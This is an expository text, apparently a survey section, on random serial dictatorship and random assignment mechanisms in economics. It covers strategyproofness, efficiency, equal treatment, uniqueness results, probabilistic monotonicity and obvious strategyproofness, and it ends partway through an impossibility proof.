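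3. If agent 3 also swapped c and a, all three reports would agree and each agent would get b with probability 1/3. By upper invariance, agent 3 has the same chance of b before this swap, so agents 1 and 2 have 1/3 each as well. For agent 1, this leaves a probability of 1/6 for c.

At the running profile, agent 1 therefore gets a with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6, and agent 2 gets a with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3, the same as under RSD.

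Ben Zaquen and Holzman use this kind of argument to prove that only RSD satisfies the three properties for three agents and three or more objects. When the agents have three different favourites, efficiency gives each agent her favourite. The proof shows that if a mechanism differs from RSD at some other profile, it must also differ at one where all three agents have the same favourite. There, each agent gets the favourite with probability 1/3, agents who share a second choice have equal chances of it, and nobody gets anything worse than her third choice. These conditions fix every probability, so the mechanism cannot differ from RSD there.

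For three agents and three objects, one can also weaken equal treatment to require only that no agent strictly envies another agent with the same ranking. According to *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014), RSD is still the only strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanism that satisfies this condition.

### Outside options

The conjecture that only RSD satisfies the three axioms first failed for problems in which agents may rank an outside option anywhere. Erdil's *Strategy-proof stochastic assignment* (2014) gives other mechanisms that satisfy them in this case. Such mechanisms exist because RSD can waste objects when agents have outside options. Basteck and Ehlers's *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) gives an example with four agents and three objects in which, under RSD, an object goes to nobody with probability 1/6 and an agent who wants it gets nothing with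 probability 1/6.

Erdil's result left open the case in which every agent prefers every object to nothing.

### Changing RSD at a few profiles

Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, settled that case by constructing other mechanisms for at least five agents and at least five objects. The construction starts from RSD and moves a small probability ε at a few profiles. Suppose there are five objects, a to e, and agents 2, 3 and 4 submit rankings that begin as follows:

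- Agent 2: e, a, c
- Agent 3: e, b, c
- Agent 4: e, d, c

Suppose also that agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, d, e. Agent 5 may submit any ranking. The new mechanism shifts probability ε from c to b for agent 1 and from b to c for agent 5. It leaves the other three agents' probabilities unchanged.

To check ex-post efficiency, we need to find efficient assignments whose probabilities can change by ε to produce this result. The following four do so, and each is efficient because a serial dictatorship produces it.

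| Order of choice | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3, 1, 5 | c | a | b | e | d | −ε |
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | a | c | e | d | b | −ε |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | b | a | e | d | c | +ε |
| 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 | a | c | b | e | d | +ε |

RSD gives each order a probability of 1/120, so no probability becomes negative if ε is smaller than that.

The mechanism makes a similar change whenever agent 1 prefers both a and b to c and d, wherever she puts e. It moves ε from the better of c and d to the worse of a and b. Only agent 1 can affect her own change, so hers are the only new incentives to check. If she truly ranks a, b, c, d, e, three swaps matter:

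- If she swaps b and c, the profile no longer fits the pattern and she loses the extra chance of b.
- If she swaps a and b, the extra ε goes to a instead of b, which she prefers. But whenever both are still available at her turn, she now gets b instead of a. This happens in several of the 120 orders, for instance when agent 2 chooses first and she chooses second, so she loses more than ε.
- If she swaps c and d, the mechanism takes ε from d instead of c, which she also prefers. But under the order 4, 2, 3, 1, 5 she now gets d instead of c, and this alone costs her more than ε.

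This works because the adjustment preserves the swap conditions. Upper and lower invariance are equations, so a swap may alter the adjustment only for the two swapped objects, as is true in each of these cases. Swap monotonicity is an inequality, and RSD satisfies it with enough slack to absorb the adjustment at the swaps where the adjustment works against it.

The mechanism does not treat equals equally, because it reserves a role for each agent. Averaging it over all ways of assigning the roles gives equal treatment and preserves efficiency and strategyproofness. Averaging over the names of the objects as well makes it neutral. The result still differs from random serial dictatorship, because some profiles fit the pattern in only one way.

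Without agent 5, the same construction works for four agents and five or more objects. Agent 1 gains and nobody loses, because the extra chance of b comes from cases in which b was unassigned. The new mechanism therefore dominates RSD, meaning that its lotteries stochastically dominate those of RSD for every agent at every profile, and strictly at some profiles.

### The sizes at which RSD is the only mechanism

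In February 2026, Ben Zaquen and Holzman determined for which numbers of agents and objects efficiency, equal treatment and strategyproofness leave only random serial dictatorship when agents must rank the outside option last. Even then, some agents get nothing if there are more agents than objects.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 or more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | only RSD | only RSD | only RSD | only RSD |
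| 3 agents | only RSD | only RSD | only RSD | only RSD |
| 4 agents | others | others | only RSD | others |
| 5 or more agents | others | others | others | others |

The case of four agents and four objects is thus isolated, because other mechanisms exist when four agents share three or five objects. For years it was the smallest unsolved case with as many objects as agents, and its solution looked like evidence for the general conjecture.

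The table assumes that agents may submit any ranking of the objects. Brandt and colleagues found a second mechanism for four agents and four objects when all agents must agree on the order of b, c and d and may differ only in where they put a. Suppose agent 1 ranks a, b, c, d, agent 2 ranks b, a, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank b, c, d, a. Under RSD, agent 1 gets a with probability 3/4, c with probability 1/12 and d with probability 1/6. The other mechanism divides her chance of c between agents 3 and 4 and gives her d with probability 1/4. An organiser therefore cannot rely on the table if her reporting format requires applicants to agree on the order of most objects.

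### Four agents and two objects

Ben Zaquen and Holzman describe every mechanism that satisfies the three axioms when there are two objects, so an alternative to RSD is easiest to see in that case. Suppose four agents apply for two apartments, a and b. Under the axioms, each agent gets an apartment with probability 1/2, whatever rankings they submit. If all four submit the same ranking, this follows from equal treatment. If one agent then swaps a and b in her ranking, her chance of getting nothing stays the same by lower invariance, and equal treatment gives the other three a probability of 1/2 each.

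It remains to find how likely an agent is to get her favourite. Let R be the set of agents who rank a first, and let φ(R) be the probability with which each of them gets a. Efficiency and equal treatment fix φ(R) if R has one, three or four members, at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. If R has two members, only two restrictions remain:

- φ(R) ≤ 1/2, because two agents share one apartment.
- φ(R) ≥ 1/4. In an efficient assignment, an agent in R can get b only if the other member of R gets a. The two are therefore at least as likely to receive a as b, so a must account for at least half of each member's 1/2 chance of an apartment.

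Every value between 1/4 and 1/2 gives a mechanism that satisfies the axioms. The organiser can set a separate value for each of the six pairs among the four agents. If the mechanism must be anonymous, the organiser can choose only one value.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 prefer a, and agents 3 and 4 prefer b. Under RSD, agent 1 gets a with probability 5/12, because she chooses first with probability 1/4 and second after agent 3 or 4 with probability 1/6. With probability 1/12 she chooses second after agent 2 and gets b.

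Another mechanism draws one winner from each pair whenever the agents split two against two, and otherwise runs RSD. In this example it gives every agent her favourite with probability 1/2 and never gives anyone her second choice. If agent 1 falsely reports that she prefers b, three agents now report that preference, and she gets b with probability 1/3 and a with probability 1/6. An agent who misreports to join the smaller side of a three-to-one split trades a 1/3 chance of her favourite and a 1/6 chance of the other apartment for a 1/2 chance of the other apartment. Neither misreport helps, so the mechanism is strategyproof. It also dominates RSD, since it raises each agent's chance of her favourite from 5/12 to 1/2 in this example and never leaves an agent worse off.

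The gain does not vanish in larger problems. Suppose a hundred agents apply for two apartments and half prefer each one. By the general formulas, each agent gets her favourite with probability about 1.5 percent under RSD and 2 percent under the best mechanism that satisfies the axioms. The first two agents to choose under RSD sometimes have the same favourite, so only one of them gets it, whereas picking one agent from each half would give both their favourites.

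### What the uniqueness proofs assume

Where RSD is unique, Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that strategyproofness can be weakened to upper and lower invariance, and for two objects to lower invariance alone. At these sizes, an organiser who keeps equal treatment and efficiency therefore has no alternative to RSD even after giving up swap monotonicity. Any other mechanism with those two properties must violate one of the invariance conditions, as PS violates lower invariance.

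They also replace ex-post efficiency with two weaker conditions. Support efficiency requires that an agent get an object with positive probability only if some efficient assignment gives it to her. Under the full assignment property, an agent who gets an object in every efficient assignment must always get one, and an object that is used in every efficient assignment must always go to someone. The full assignment property always holds when there are as many objects as agents.

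An example from Brandt and colleagues shows how much weaker support efficiency is. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d and agents 3 and 4 rank b, a, c, d. Agents 1 and 2 each get b with probability 1/2, agents 3 and 4 each get a with probability 1/2, and everyone gets c and d with probability 1/4 each. Every agent receives each object in some efficient assignment, so support efficiency holds. But every efficient assignment gives a to agent 1 or 2, or b to agent 3 or 4. Neither ever happens under these probabilities, so no lottery over efficient assignments can produce them.

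For four agents and four objects, Ben Zaquen and Holzman use induction on the number of disagreements, where a disagreement is a pair of agents ordering a pair of objects differently. If there are none, everyone gets each object with probability 1/4. Otherwise, they look for an agent who ranks two objects next to each other in an order that at most one of the other three agents shares. Swapping these objects in her ranking reduces the number of disagreements, so the probabilities after the swap are already known. By invariance, the swap doesn't change her chances of getting the other two objects. A second pair of this kind, or an object she cannot get in any efficient assignment, then determines her chances of getting the swapped objects. Once three agents' probabilities are known, the fourth agent gets what is left. The method fails at a limited set of profiles, which they check one by one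 in an appendix.

### The computer results for four and five agents

Before this proof, the evidence for four agents came from computer calculations. Brandt and colleagues translated the question into linear algebra, treating every probability at every profile as an unknown, as in automated mechanism design. Linear equations in these unknowns express equal treatment, support efficiency, the two invariance conditions and the requirement that the rows and columns of each table sum to 1.

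If these equations have a solution other than RSD, it may contain negative numbers. But mixing a small enough share of it with RSD gives another solution with no negative entries, because RSD gives positive probability to everything that support efficiency allows. RSD is therefore the only mechanism with these properties exactly when the equations have a single solution, which means their matrix has full rank. With n agents and n objects there are n²(n!)ⁿ unknowns, about 5.3 million for four agents and 622 billion for five.

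If the equations have only one solution for a given number of agents, the original conjecture holds for that number. A second solution would not by itself refute the conjecture, because the equations leave out swap monotonicity and use the weaker version of efficiency. In early versions of their paper, Brandt and colleagues reported that a program had found only one solution for up to five agents. They withdrew this result in a first-page note in a later version because they doubted that the program was correct. That version still includes the theorem and the conclusion that any other mechanism would need at least six agents.

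Efficiency, equal treatment and strategyproofness leave only random serial dictatorship when there are four agents, but not when there are five. The mechanism that Basteck and Ehlers constructed for five agents and five objects satisfies even the stronger axioms, so the equations have more than one solution. Fedor Sandomirskiy confirmed the four-agent case in 2022 with a separate computer-aided proof that also assumed anonymity and neutrality. Ben Zaquen and Holzman's proof needs neither assumption.

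### Bounded invariance

The three axioms are too weak to single out RSD in most problems, so ruling out the other mechanisms takes another property of RSD. Basteck and Ehlers consider bounded invariance, which requires that if an agent changes her ranking only below some object, nobody's chance of getting that object changes. Upper invariance requires this only for the agent's own chance.

The change to RSD for four agents and five objects violates this condition. Suppose agent 1 ranks b above a, so her extra probability ε goes to a. She receives it only if agent 2 ranks e, a, c at the top. If agent 2 moves c down a place, agent 1 loses the extra chance of a, even though agent 2's ranking from the top down to a is unchanged.

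Basteck and Ehlers proved that no strategyproof and boundedly invariant mechanism dominates RSD, or any other mechanism that is ex-post efficient, strategyproof and boundedly invariant. An organiser who accepts bounded invariance can therefore defend RSD, even though it is not the only candidate, because any strategyproof and boundedly invariant alternative that helps someone also hurts someone.

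This defence is sound when there are as many objects as agents, but not for all numbers of objects and agents. With two objects, bounded invariance imposes no restriction, because an agent who keeps her first choice has not changed her ranking. The mechanism that draws one winner from each pair therefore satisfies it and still dominates RSD.

Bounded invariance does not make RSD unique either. For at least six objects, and at least as many agents as the number of objects minus one, Ben Zaquen and Holzman construct another mechanism that satisfies the three axioms, anonymity, neutrality and bounded invariance. With six objects and six agents, for example, the mechanism departs from RSD when agents 1 to 4 all rank a first and b second, and each has a different third choice among the remaining four objects. Agent 5 then gets ε more of her second choice among those four than under RSD and ε less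 of her third, and agent 6 makes the opposite exchange. If one of the first four agents changes her third choice, the exchange stops. This is consistent with bounded invariance because she ranks only a and b above her third choice, and the exchange never affects either object. Averaging over all relabelings of agents and objects completes the construction.

With five agents and six objects, there is no agent 6, so agent 5 gains and no other agent loses. This mechanism therefore also dominates RSD while satisfying bounded invariance, which means Basteck and Ehlers's result does not extend to problems with more objects than agents.

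Ben Zaquen and Holzman considered two further properties of RSD. The first is a version of non-bossiness for probabilities, which requires that a change in an agent's report affect other agents' probabilities only if it affects her own. The mechanism described above already satisfies it. The second, cross monotonicity, requires that when an agent moves an object up one place in her ranking, nobody else become more likely to get it. With at least eight objects and at least one fewer agent than objects, a similar mechanism satisfies both properties and all the earlier ones. Adding non-bossiness and neutrality to the three axioms therefore does not leave only one mechanism, so Svensson's theorem has no simple counterpart here. The stronger conditions that single out RSD, such as Basteck's version of monotonicity, concern the probabilities of whole assignments or the way agents make their choices.

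Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that, without bounded invariance, a mechanism that satisfies the three axioms can dominate RSD if there are at least two more agents than objects, or if there are at least four agents and more objects than agents. The question is open for five or more agents with an equal number of objects, and for four or more agents with exactly one fewer object than agents.

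## Stronger conditions that single out random serial dictatorship

Strategyproofness restricts how an agent's report affects her own chances, but not how it affects everyone else's. Two theorems use stronger versions of it to single out RSD even where the three axioms admit other mechanisms. Basteck restricts how the probabilities of whole assignments respond to the reports. *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair* (Pycia and Troyan 2024; published in *Econometrica*, September 2026) requires that an agent can see that reporting truthfully is her best choice without working through what the others might do.

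### Probabilistic monotonicity

Basteck extends the monotonicity of deterministic mechanisms to lotteries. Probabilistic monotonicity requires that an assignment not become less likely when agents change their rankings, as long as no agent moves an object from below her assigned one to above it. At the running profile, agents 1, 2 and 3 rank a, b, c; b, a, c; and b, c, a, and RSD gives them a, b and c respectively with probability 1/2. If agent 3 moves c to the top of her ranking, the probability of this assignment must not fall, and under RSD it rises to 1.

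Basteck proves that RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies probabilistic monotonicity, ex-post efficiency and the stronger version of equal treatment of equals, which applies to whole assignments. The theorem holds for any numbers of agents and objects, including when objects have several copies, and whether agents may rank an outside option anywhere or must rank it last. RSD satisfies probabilistic monotonicity because serial dictatorships are monotonic. If preferences change so that nothing moves above the object each agent receives in an assignment, every order of the agents that produced that assignment before the change still produces it.

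Like strategyproofness, probabilistic monotonicity splits into three conditions on adjacent swaps. Suppose an agent moves y from just below x to just above it.

- Assignment swap monotonicity: no assignment that gives her y becomes less likely, and if none of them becomes more likely, the whole lottery stays the same.
- Upper assignment invariance: every assignment that gives her an object she ranks above both x and y keeps its probability.
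- Lower assignment invariance: every assignment that gives her an object she ranks below both x and y keeps its probability.

The three conditions are sufficient because we can move from the first profile to the second by adjacent swaps that never lower anyone's assigned object. Each swap either does not involve the swapping agent's assigned object, so the assignment's probability is unchanged, or moves that object up, so the probability does not fall. Conversely, if a swap does not involve the agent's assigned object, probabilistic monotonicity applies in both directions, so the assignment's probability stays the same.

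An agent's chance of getting an object is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments that give it to her. Adding up the three stronger conditions over these assignments therefore gives the three conditions that make up strategyproofness. Strategyproofness does not imply the stronger conditions, because a sum can stay the same while its terms change.

This happens with the two-apartment mechanism from the last section. When two agents prefer a and two prefer b, the mechanism draws one winner from each pair. Otherwise it runs RSD. Here agents 1 and 2 prefer a, and agents 3 and 4 prefer b. The table lists the assignments in which agent 3 gets nothing, before and after she swaps a and b in her ranking.

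| Apartment a, apartment b | One winner per pair, before | Same mechanism, after | RSD, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, agent 4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2, agent 4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Agent 1, agent 2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Agent 2, agent 1 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Strategyproofness requires only that the total stay the same. Because agent 3 ranks getting nothing below both apartments, lower assignment invariance requires every row to stay the same. The mechanism that draws one winner from each pair violates this condition, while RSD satisfies it.

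### Two equivalent versions

Given efficiency and equal treatment, Basteck shows that one can replace probabilistic monotonicity with either of two other requirements.

The first is strategyproofness together with weak object-wise non-bossiness. The latter requires that if an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in her ranking and her chance of getting some object z does not change, then every assignment that gives her z keeps its probability. For strategyproof deterministic mechanisms, this is the same as ordinary non-bossiness. For lotteries, it is stronger than the version that Ben Zaquen and Holzman added to the three axioms without singling out RSD, which applies only if the agent's entire lottery stays the same. In the example above, agent 3's chances of a and b both change, so their version does not apply. Her chance of getting nothing does not change, so the object-wise version applies,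 and the mechanism violates it. Any mechanism that improves on RSD while satisfying the three axioms must violate this condition.

The other is pairwise responsiveness, which Gibbard introduced for voting rules. If an agent swaps x and y, every assignment that gives her neither of them must keep its probability. This combines upper and lower assignment invariance. It does not restrict the direction in which probability moves between x and y, so by itself it allows a mechanism that makes an agent less likely to get an object when she ranks it higher. Efficiency and equal treatment rule such mechanisms out.

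In voting, where people have strict preferences over all outcomes, strategyproofness implies probabilistic monotonicity. This implication fails in assignment problems because agents are indifferent between all assignments that give them the same object. Basteck regards his theorem, which uses probabilistic monotonicity in place of strategyproofness, as the counterpart of the voting theorem on lotteries over dictatorships, which Gibbard credited to Hugo Sonnenschein.

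The theorem also covers mechanisms that ask agents for utilities. If two lists of utilities give the same rankings, probabilistic monotonicity applies in both directions, so the lottery must be the same for both. An organiser who accepts the condition therefore cannot take into account how strongly agents prefer one object to another. As a result, RSD is still the only mechanism that qualifies even if equal treatment is required only for agents with identical utilities.

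### Pushing objects to the bottom

The proof is easiest to follow with as many objects as agents and one copy of each. Suppose a mechanism satisfies pairwise responsiveness, ex-post efficiency and equal treatment but differs from RSD. Then at some profile the two give some assignment different probabilities. Both give inefficient assignments probability 0, so this assignment is efficient and some serial dictatorship produces it.

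1. Let i be the agent who chooses last in this serial dictatorship, and let z be the object left for her. All the others prefer their own objects to z. Let each of them move z to the bottom of her ranking, one swap at a time. No swap involves the object that the agent receives, so the assignment keeps its probability under both mechanisms, and they still differ.
2. Now look at all profiles at which everyone except i ranks z last. Suppose that at one of them the mechanisms differ on an assignment that gives i something she prefers to z. Then she can move z to the bottom too, and the mechanisms differ at a profile where everyone ranks z last.
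3. Suppose there is no such profile. Then i gets z in every assignment on which the mechanisms differ. If she got something worse, she could move z to the top without changing the probability of the assignment. But she and the agent who has z, and ranks it last, would then both gain from a swap. The assignment would be inefficient, and both mechanisms would give it probability 0. In this case, fix i's ranking at a profile where the mechanisms differ and leave her out of the later rounds.
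4. Repeat the argument with the last agent who chooses an object other than z. The others move her object down to just above z, and so on.

After n − 1 rounds, where n is the number of agents, all agents still taking part have the same ranking, and the mechanisms still differ at some such profile. Since probabilities sum to 1, the mechanism must make some assignment more likely than RSD does and another less likely. Any agents left out in step 3 receive the same objects in both assignments, so the two differ only in how agents with identical rankings share the remaining objects. Equal treatment then requires each mechanism to make the two assignments equally likely. This is a contradiction, so the mechanism must be RSD.

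The proof uses equal treatment only at the end, when the rankings agree. It resembles the swap proofs for three and four agents in the last section, but it tracks the probability of one whole assignment from profile to profile. The three axioms alone do not allow this, because under them an assignment can lose probability when an agent swaps, in her ranking, two objects that she does not receive in that assignment.

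### Drawing roles at random

Basteck's theorem also explains older results about deterministic mechanisms with random roles. In one such mechanism, called the core from random endowments, an organiser distributes the objects at random and the agents trade them by top trading cycles. Top trading cycles finds the core, which is the only assignment that no group could improve on by trading its own initial objects among its members. In *Random Serial Dictatorship and the Core from Random Endowments in House Allocation*, Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez (1998) proved that the core from random endowments and RSD produce the same lottery. According to Manea, they argued that this equivalence justifies the wide use of RSD.

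The running profile has six possible orders of choice and six possible distributions of the objects. The table also covers a mechanism with a broker, in which one agent brokers a, another owns b and the third owns c.

| Objects of agents 1, 2, 3 | Orders of choice under serial dictatorship | Initial objects of agents 1, 2, 3 under top trading cycles | Broker of a, owner of b, owner of c |
|---|---|---|---|
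| a, b, c | 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; 2, 3, 1 | a, b, c; b, a, c; c, b, a | 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; 3, 2, 1 |
| a, c, b | 1, 3, 2; 3, 1, 2 | a, c, b; b, c, a | 2, 3, 1; 3, 1, 2 |
| c, a, b | 3, 2, 1 | c, a, b | 1, 3, 2 |

For instance, if agents 1, 2 and 3 start with c, a and b respectively, then agent 3 keeps b. Agent 2 then keeps a, which she prefers to c, and agent 1 is left with c. Under all three mechanisms, the assignments in the table have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

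Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, had independently proved the equivalence in 1996 by matching every order of choice with one distribution of the initial objects. His paper *An exact analysis of stable allocation* shows that when n agents have random rankings, the ranks of the objects they receive add up to (n + 1)Hₙ − n on average, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With a hundred agents, the average agent gets roughly her fourth choice, whether the agents trade or choose in turn.

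Several economists extended the equivalence to larger classes of mechanisms, and *Random Serial Dictatorship* (Bade 2018) then proved it for every deterministic mechanism that is Pareto efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy. This class includes all trading cycles mechanisms, even those with brokers. An organiser who treats everybody alike therefore gains nothing by choosing an elaborate system of ownership over a serial dictatorship. Ownership matters only if the roles depend on something about the agents, such as who currently lives in an apartment.

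This result follows from Basteck's theorem. Strategyproofness and non-bossiness make a deterministic mechanism monotonic under every assignment of roles. So if an assignment of roles produces an outcome at one profile, it also produces that outcome at any profile where no agent has moved a new object above the one she receives. The outcome therefore cannot become less likely. Every outcome is efficient. If two agents with identical rankings exchange roles, they exchange objects, and both assignments of roles are equally likely, so the two are treated equally. The average thus has all three properties in the theorem and must be RSD.

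Bade's own proof turns the mechanism into a serial dictatorship through small changes that leave the averaged lottery the same. When the mechanism is top trading cycles in which roles 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c, the first change gives role 1 both a and b, and role 2 inherits whichever of them role 1 leaves. At the running profile, this changes the assignment only when agent 1 plays role 3. If agent 2 then plays role 1 and agent 3 plays role 2, the assignment changes from c, a, b to a, b, c. If agents 2 and 3 swap roles, it changes from a, b, c to c, a, b, so the average stays the same. Bade shows that swapping the two roles balances the outcomes in this way at every profile. Further steps concentrate ownership until the mechanism is a serial dictatorship, and none of them requires exchanging the roles of more than three agents.

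Averaging over random roles does not preserve every property. According to Basteck, Bade proved in 2016 that every ex-post efficient random mechanism that treats agents symmetrically violates group strategyproofness. For deterministic mechanisms, monotonicity is equivalent to group strategyproofness, but only monotonicity has a probabilistic version that still holds when roles are drawn at random.

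### Obvious strategyproofness

Pycia and Troyan model a mechanism as a game in which the agents, and possibly chance, move in turn, together with a strategy for each agent under each ranking she might have. An agent may or may not know what others did before her turn. Two mechanisms are equivalent if they produce the same lottery over assignments at every profile of rankings.

Shengwu Li introduced obvious strategyproofness in 2017. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every turn the agent can reach by following it, the worst outcome still possible from following it is at least as good as the best outcome possible from doing anything else at that turn. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if every agent has such a strategy for every ranking. Agents can then recognise their best choice even if they cannot think through the cases one by one.

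RSD meets this standard when the agents actually choose in turn. An agent who takes her favourite remaining object is certain to get it, and any other choice gives her something worse.

Random serial dictatorship (RSD) is not obviously strategyproof when the organiser collects sealed rankings and then draws the order. Suppose an agent ranks a, b, c. She may get c if she reports this truthfully and is last in the order, and she may get b if she reports b, a, c. Truthful reporting is not obviously dominant because its worst result is worse than the best result of the lie. It is still the best report for every order and every list of reports by the others, but she has to compare the two reports case by case to see this. Amsterdam asks students for their rankings in advance, so its version of RSD is not obviously strategyproof, although it satisfies probabilistic monotonicity. Pycia and Troyan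 argue that even organisers who must use sealed rankings benefit from the turn-taking version, because they can describe it to explain their own mechanism.

An obviously strategyproof mechanism is Pareto efficient and anonymous if and only if it is equivalent to random serial dictatorship. The theorem assumes equal numbers of agents and objects and one copy of each object. Pycia and Troyan report other mechanisms that are efficient and obviously strategyproof and treat equals equally, so anonymity, which they call symmetry, cannot be weakened to equal treatment of equals.

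Part of the proof comes from earlier work by Pycia and Troyan, whose *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (2023) showed that every obviously strategyproof mechanism is equivalent to a millipede game. In a millipede game, an agent can use her turn to take one of the objects on offer and leave, or she may be able to pass and wait for something better. If an object she was waiting for becomes unavailable, her next turn must offer her everything she could have taken before.

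The following game for three roles is an example:

- Role 1 may take a or b, or pass. If she takes an object, role 2 chooses one of the other two and role 3 gets the last.
- If role 1 passes, role 2 may take b, which leaves c for role 1 and a for role 3, or pass.
- If both pass, role 3 takes any object. If she takes a or b, role 1 gets c and role 2 gets the remaining object. If she takes c, role 1 chooses between a and b, and role 2 gets the other.

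An agent in role 1 whose favourite is c is never worse off for passing, because she then gets either c or the same choice between a and b that she had on her first turn.

Any anonymous, efficient and obviously strategyproof mechanism is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic games of this kind, each with random roles, so it is enough to show that each of these games gives the same lottery as RSD. Pycia and Troyan do this by matching every assignment of roles with an order of choice that leads to the same outcome. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c and agent 3 ranks c, b, a. If agent 3 plays role 1, agent 2 plays role 2 and agent 1 plays role 3, then agents 3 and 2 pass, agent 1 takes a, agent 3 gets c and agent 2 gets b. The matching order of choice is 3, 1, 2, although the agents move in the order 3, 2, 1. Most of the proof deals with how to order agents who pass.

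### Comparing the assumptions

Obvious strategyproofness and probabilistic monotonicity both imply strategyproofness, but neither implies the other. Basteck gives an example in which agent 1 takes her favourite of a, b and c. Agent 2 chooses next if agent 1 ranks the other two in alphabetical order, and agent 3 does otherwise. The mechanism is obviously strategyproof, because agent 1's ranking of the other two has no effect on her own object. But it is not probabilistically monotonic. If all three agents rank a, b, c and agent 1 then swaps b and c, the probability that agents 1, 2 and 3 get a, b and c falls from 1 to 0, although no one has moved anything above her object. Conversely, top trading cycles is monotonic, but Li showed that no game implements it in obviously dominant strategies.

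Of the two approaches, only Bade's theorem applies to top trading cycles, and only Pycia and Troyan's argument applies to the bossy mechanism in Basteck's example. Both mechanisms become RSD once the roles are random.

| | Basteck | Pycia and Troyan | Bade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms covered | Any function from rankings to lotteries over assignments | Games that agents play in turns | Deterministic mechanisms with random roles |
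| Fairness | Equal treatment for whole assignments | Anonymity | Follows from the random roles |
| Condition besides efficiency and fairness | Probabilistic monotonicity | Obvious strategyproofness | Strategyproofness and non-bossiness |
| Numbers of agents and objects | Any | Equal | Any |
| Outside option | Anywhere in the ranking, or last | None | Last |

Which of the two characterizations better helps an organiser defend RSD depends on which condition she can justify to the participants. Obvious strategyproofness spares agents difficult reasoning, but it excludes alternatives only if she insists on a game that has this property. If someone proposes running one of the other mechanisms from the last section with sealed rankings, she can't object that it isn't obviously strategyproof, because RSD with sealed rankings isn't either. Probabilistic monotonicity does apply to sealed rankings.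 The idea behind it is that an assignment should not become less likely when it rises in the agents' rankings. But agents care only about their own objects, and the mechanism that draws one winner from each pair gives every agent at least as good a lottery as RSD does, even though it violates the condition.

Pycia and Troyan's theorem has two further consequences. First, RSD meets stricter standards of simplicity, which exclude obviously strategyproof games that require agents to plan several moves ahead, so an organiser who wants efficiency and anonymity loses nothing by adopting them. Second, if exchanging the rankings of any two agents always gives an equally likely profile, then all efficient and obviously strategyproof mechanisms, anonymous or not, have the same expected number of agents who get their first choice. The same holds for other statistics that ignore the agents' names.

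All these equivalences assume that agents follow their dominant strategies. *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* reports an experiment that compared RSD with top trading cycles from random endowments. RSD did better, probably because subjects played their dominant strategy more often under it. Subjects who were very good or very poor at reasoning through different cases generally played their dominant strategies.

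## What strategyproofness rules out, and how far it can be relaxed

RSD is strategyproof and ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. An organiser who wants more efficiency or fairness will usually find that no strategyproof mechanism provides it, so she has to decide how much strategyproofness matters to her. Many organisers have chosen mechanisms that are not strategyproof. Mennle and Seuken's examples include school districts such as Minneapolis and Seattle, which use versions of the Boston mechanism, and Teach for America, which has placed teachers in American schools with a mechanism that tries to give them highly ranked positions.

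### More efficiency than RSD provides

Suppose agents report their utilities and not just their rankings. A mechanism is ex-ante efficient if no other table of probabilities would raise one agent's expected utility without lowering another's. It is symmetric if agents with the same utilities get the same expected utility. Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that with three or more agents, no strategyproof mechanism is both ex-ante efficient and symmetric. Anno (2024), in *Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems*, shows that the conflict remains under a weaker form of symmetry. The artificial market of Hylland and Zeckhauser is ex-ante efficient and symmetric, so it is not strategyproof.

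A mechanism that collects only rankings cannot be expected to reach ex-ante efficiency, which depends on the utilities. Ordinal efficiency is a weaker requirement, met when no other table of assignment probabilities stochastically dominates the chosen one for everybody. But Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that with four or more agents and an equal number of objects, no strategyproof mechanism is ordinally efficient and also treats equals equally. With three agents or fewer, ordinal and ex-post efficiency coincide, so RSD has all three properties.

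Mennle and Seuken (2016), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, show that the theorem doesn't need swap monotonicity, because upper and lower invariance already conflict with ordinal efficiency and equal treatment. For the proof, suppose that a mechanism has all four properties, and let agents 1 and 2 always rank a, b, c, d. The table gives the chances that agents 3 and 4 must then have of receiving a, b, c and d, in that order, at eight profiles.

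| Profile | Agent 3 ranks | Agent 3's chances | Agent 4 ranks | Agent 4's chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a, b, c, d | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | a, b, c, d | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| II | a, b, c, d | (1/4, 1/4, 1/3, 1/6) | a, b, d, c | (1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2) |
| III | a, b, c, d | (1/4, 1/3, 1/3, 1/12) | a, d, b, c | (1/4, 0, 0, 3/4) |
| IV | a, b, d, c | (1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2) | a, b, d, c | (1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2) |
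| V | a, b, d, c | (1/4, 1/3, 1/6, 1/4) | a, d, b, c | (1/4, 0, 0, 3/4) |
| VI | b, a, c, d | (0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | a, b, c, d | (1/3, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4) |
| VII | b, a, c, d | (0, 7/12, 1/3, 1/12) | a, d, b, c | (1/3, 0, 0, 2/3) |
| VIII | b, a, d, c | (0, 7/12, at most 1/12, the rest) | a, d, b, c | (1/3, 0, at most 1/12, the rest) |

Equal treatment determines the assignment at profile I. In profile II, agent 4 swaps c and d, so by upper invariance she keeps her 1/4 chance of each of a and b. If she had any chance of c, ordinal efficiency would leave the other three no chance of d, because they prefer c to d and would trade d for her c. She would then get d for certain, contradicting her chances of a and b. So she gets d with probability 1/2, and the other three share the rest equally.

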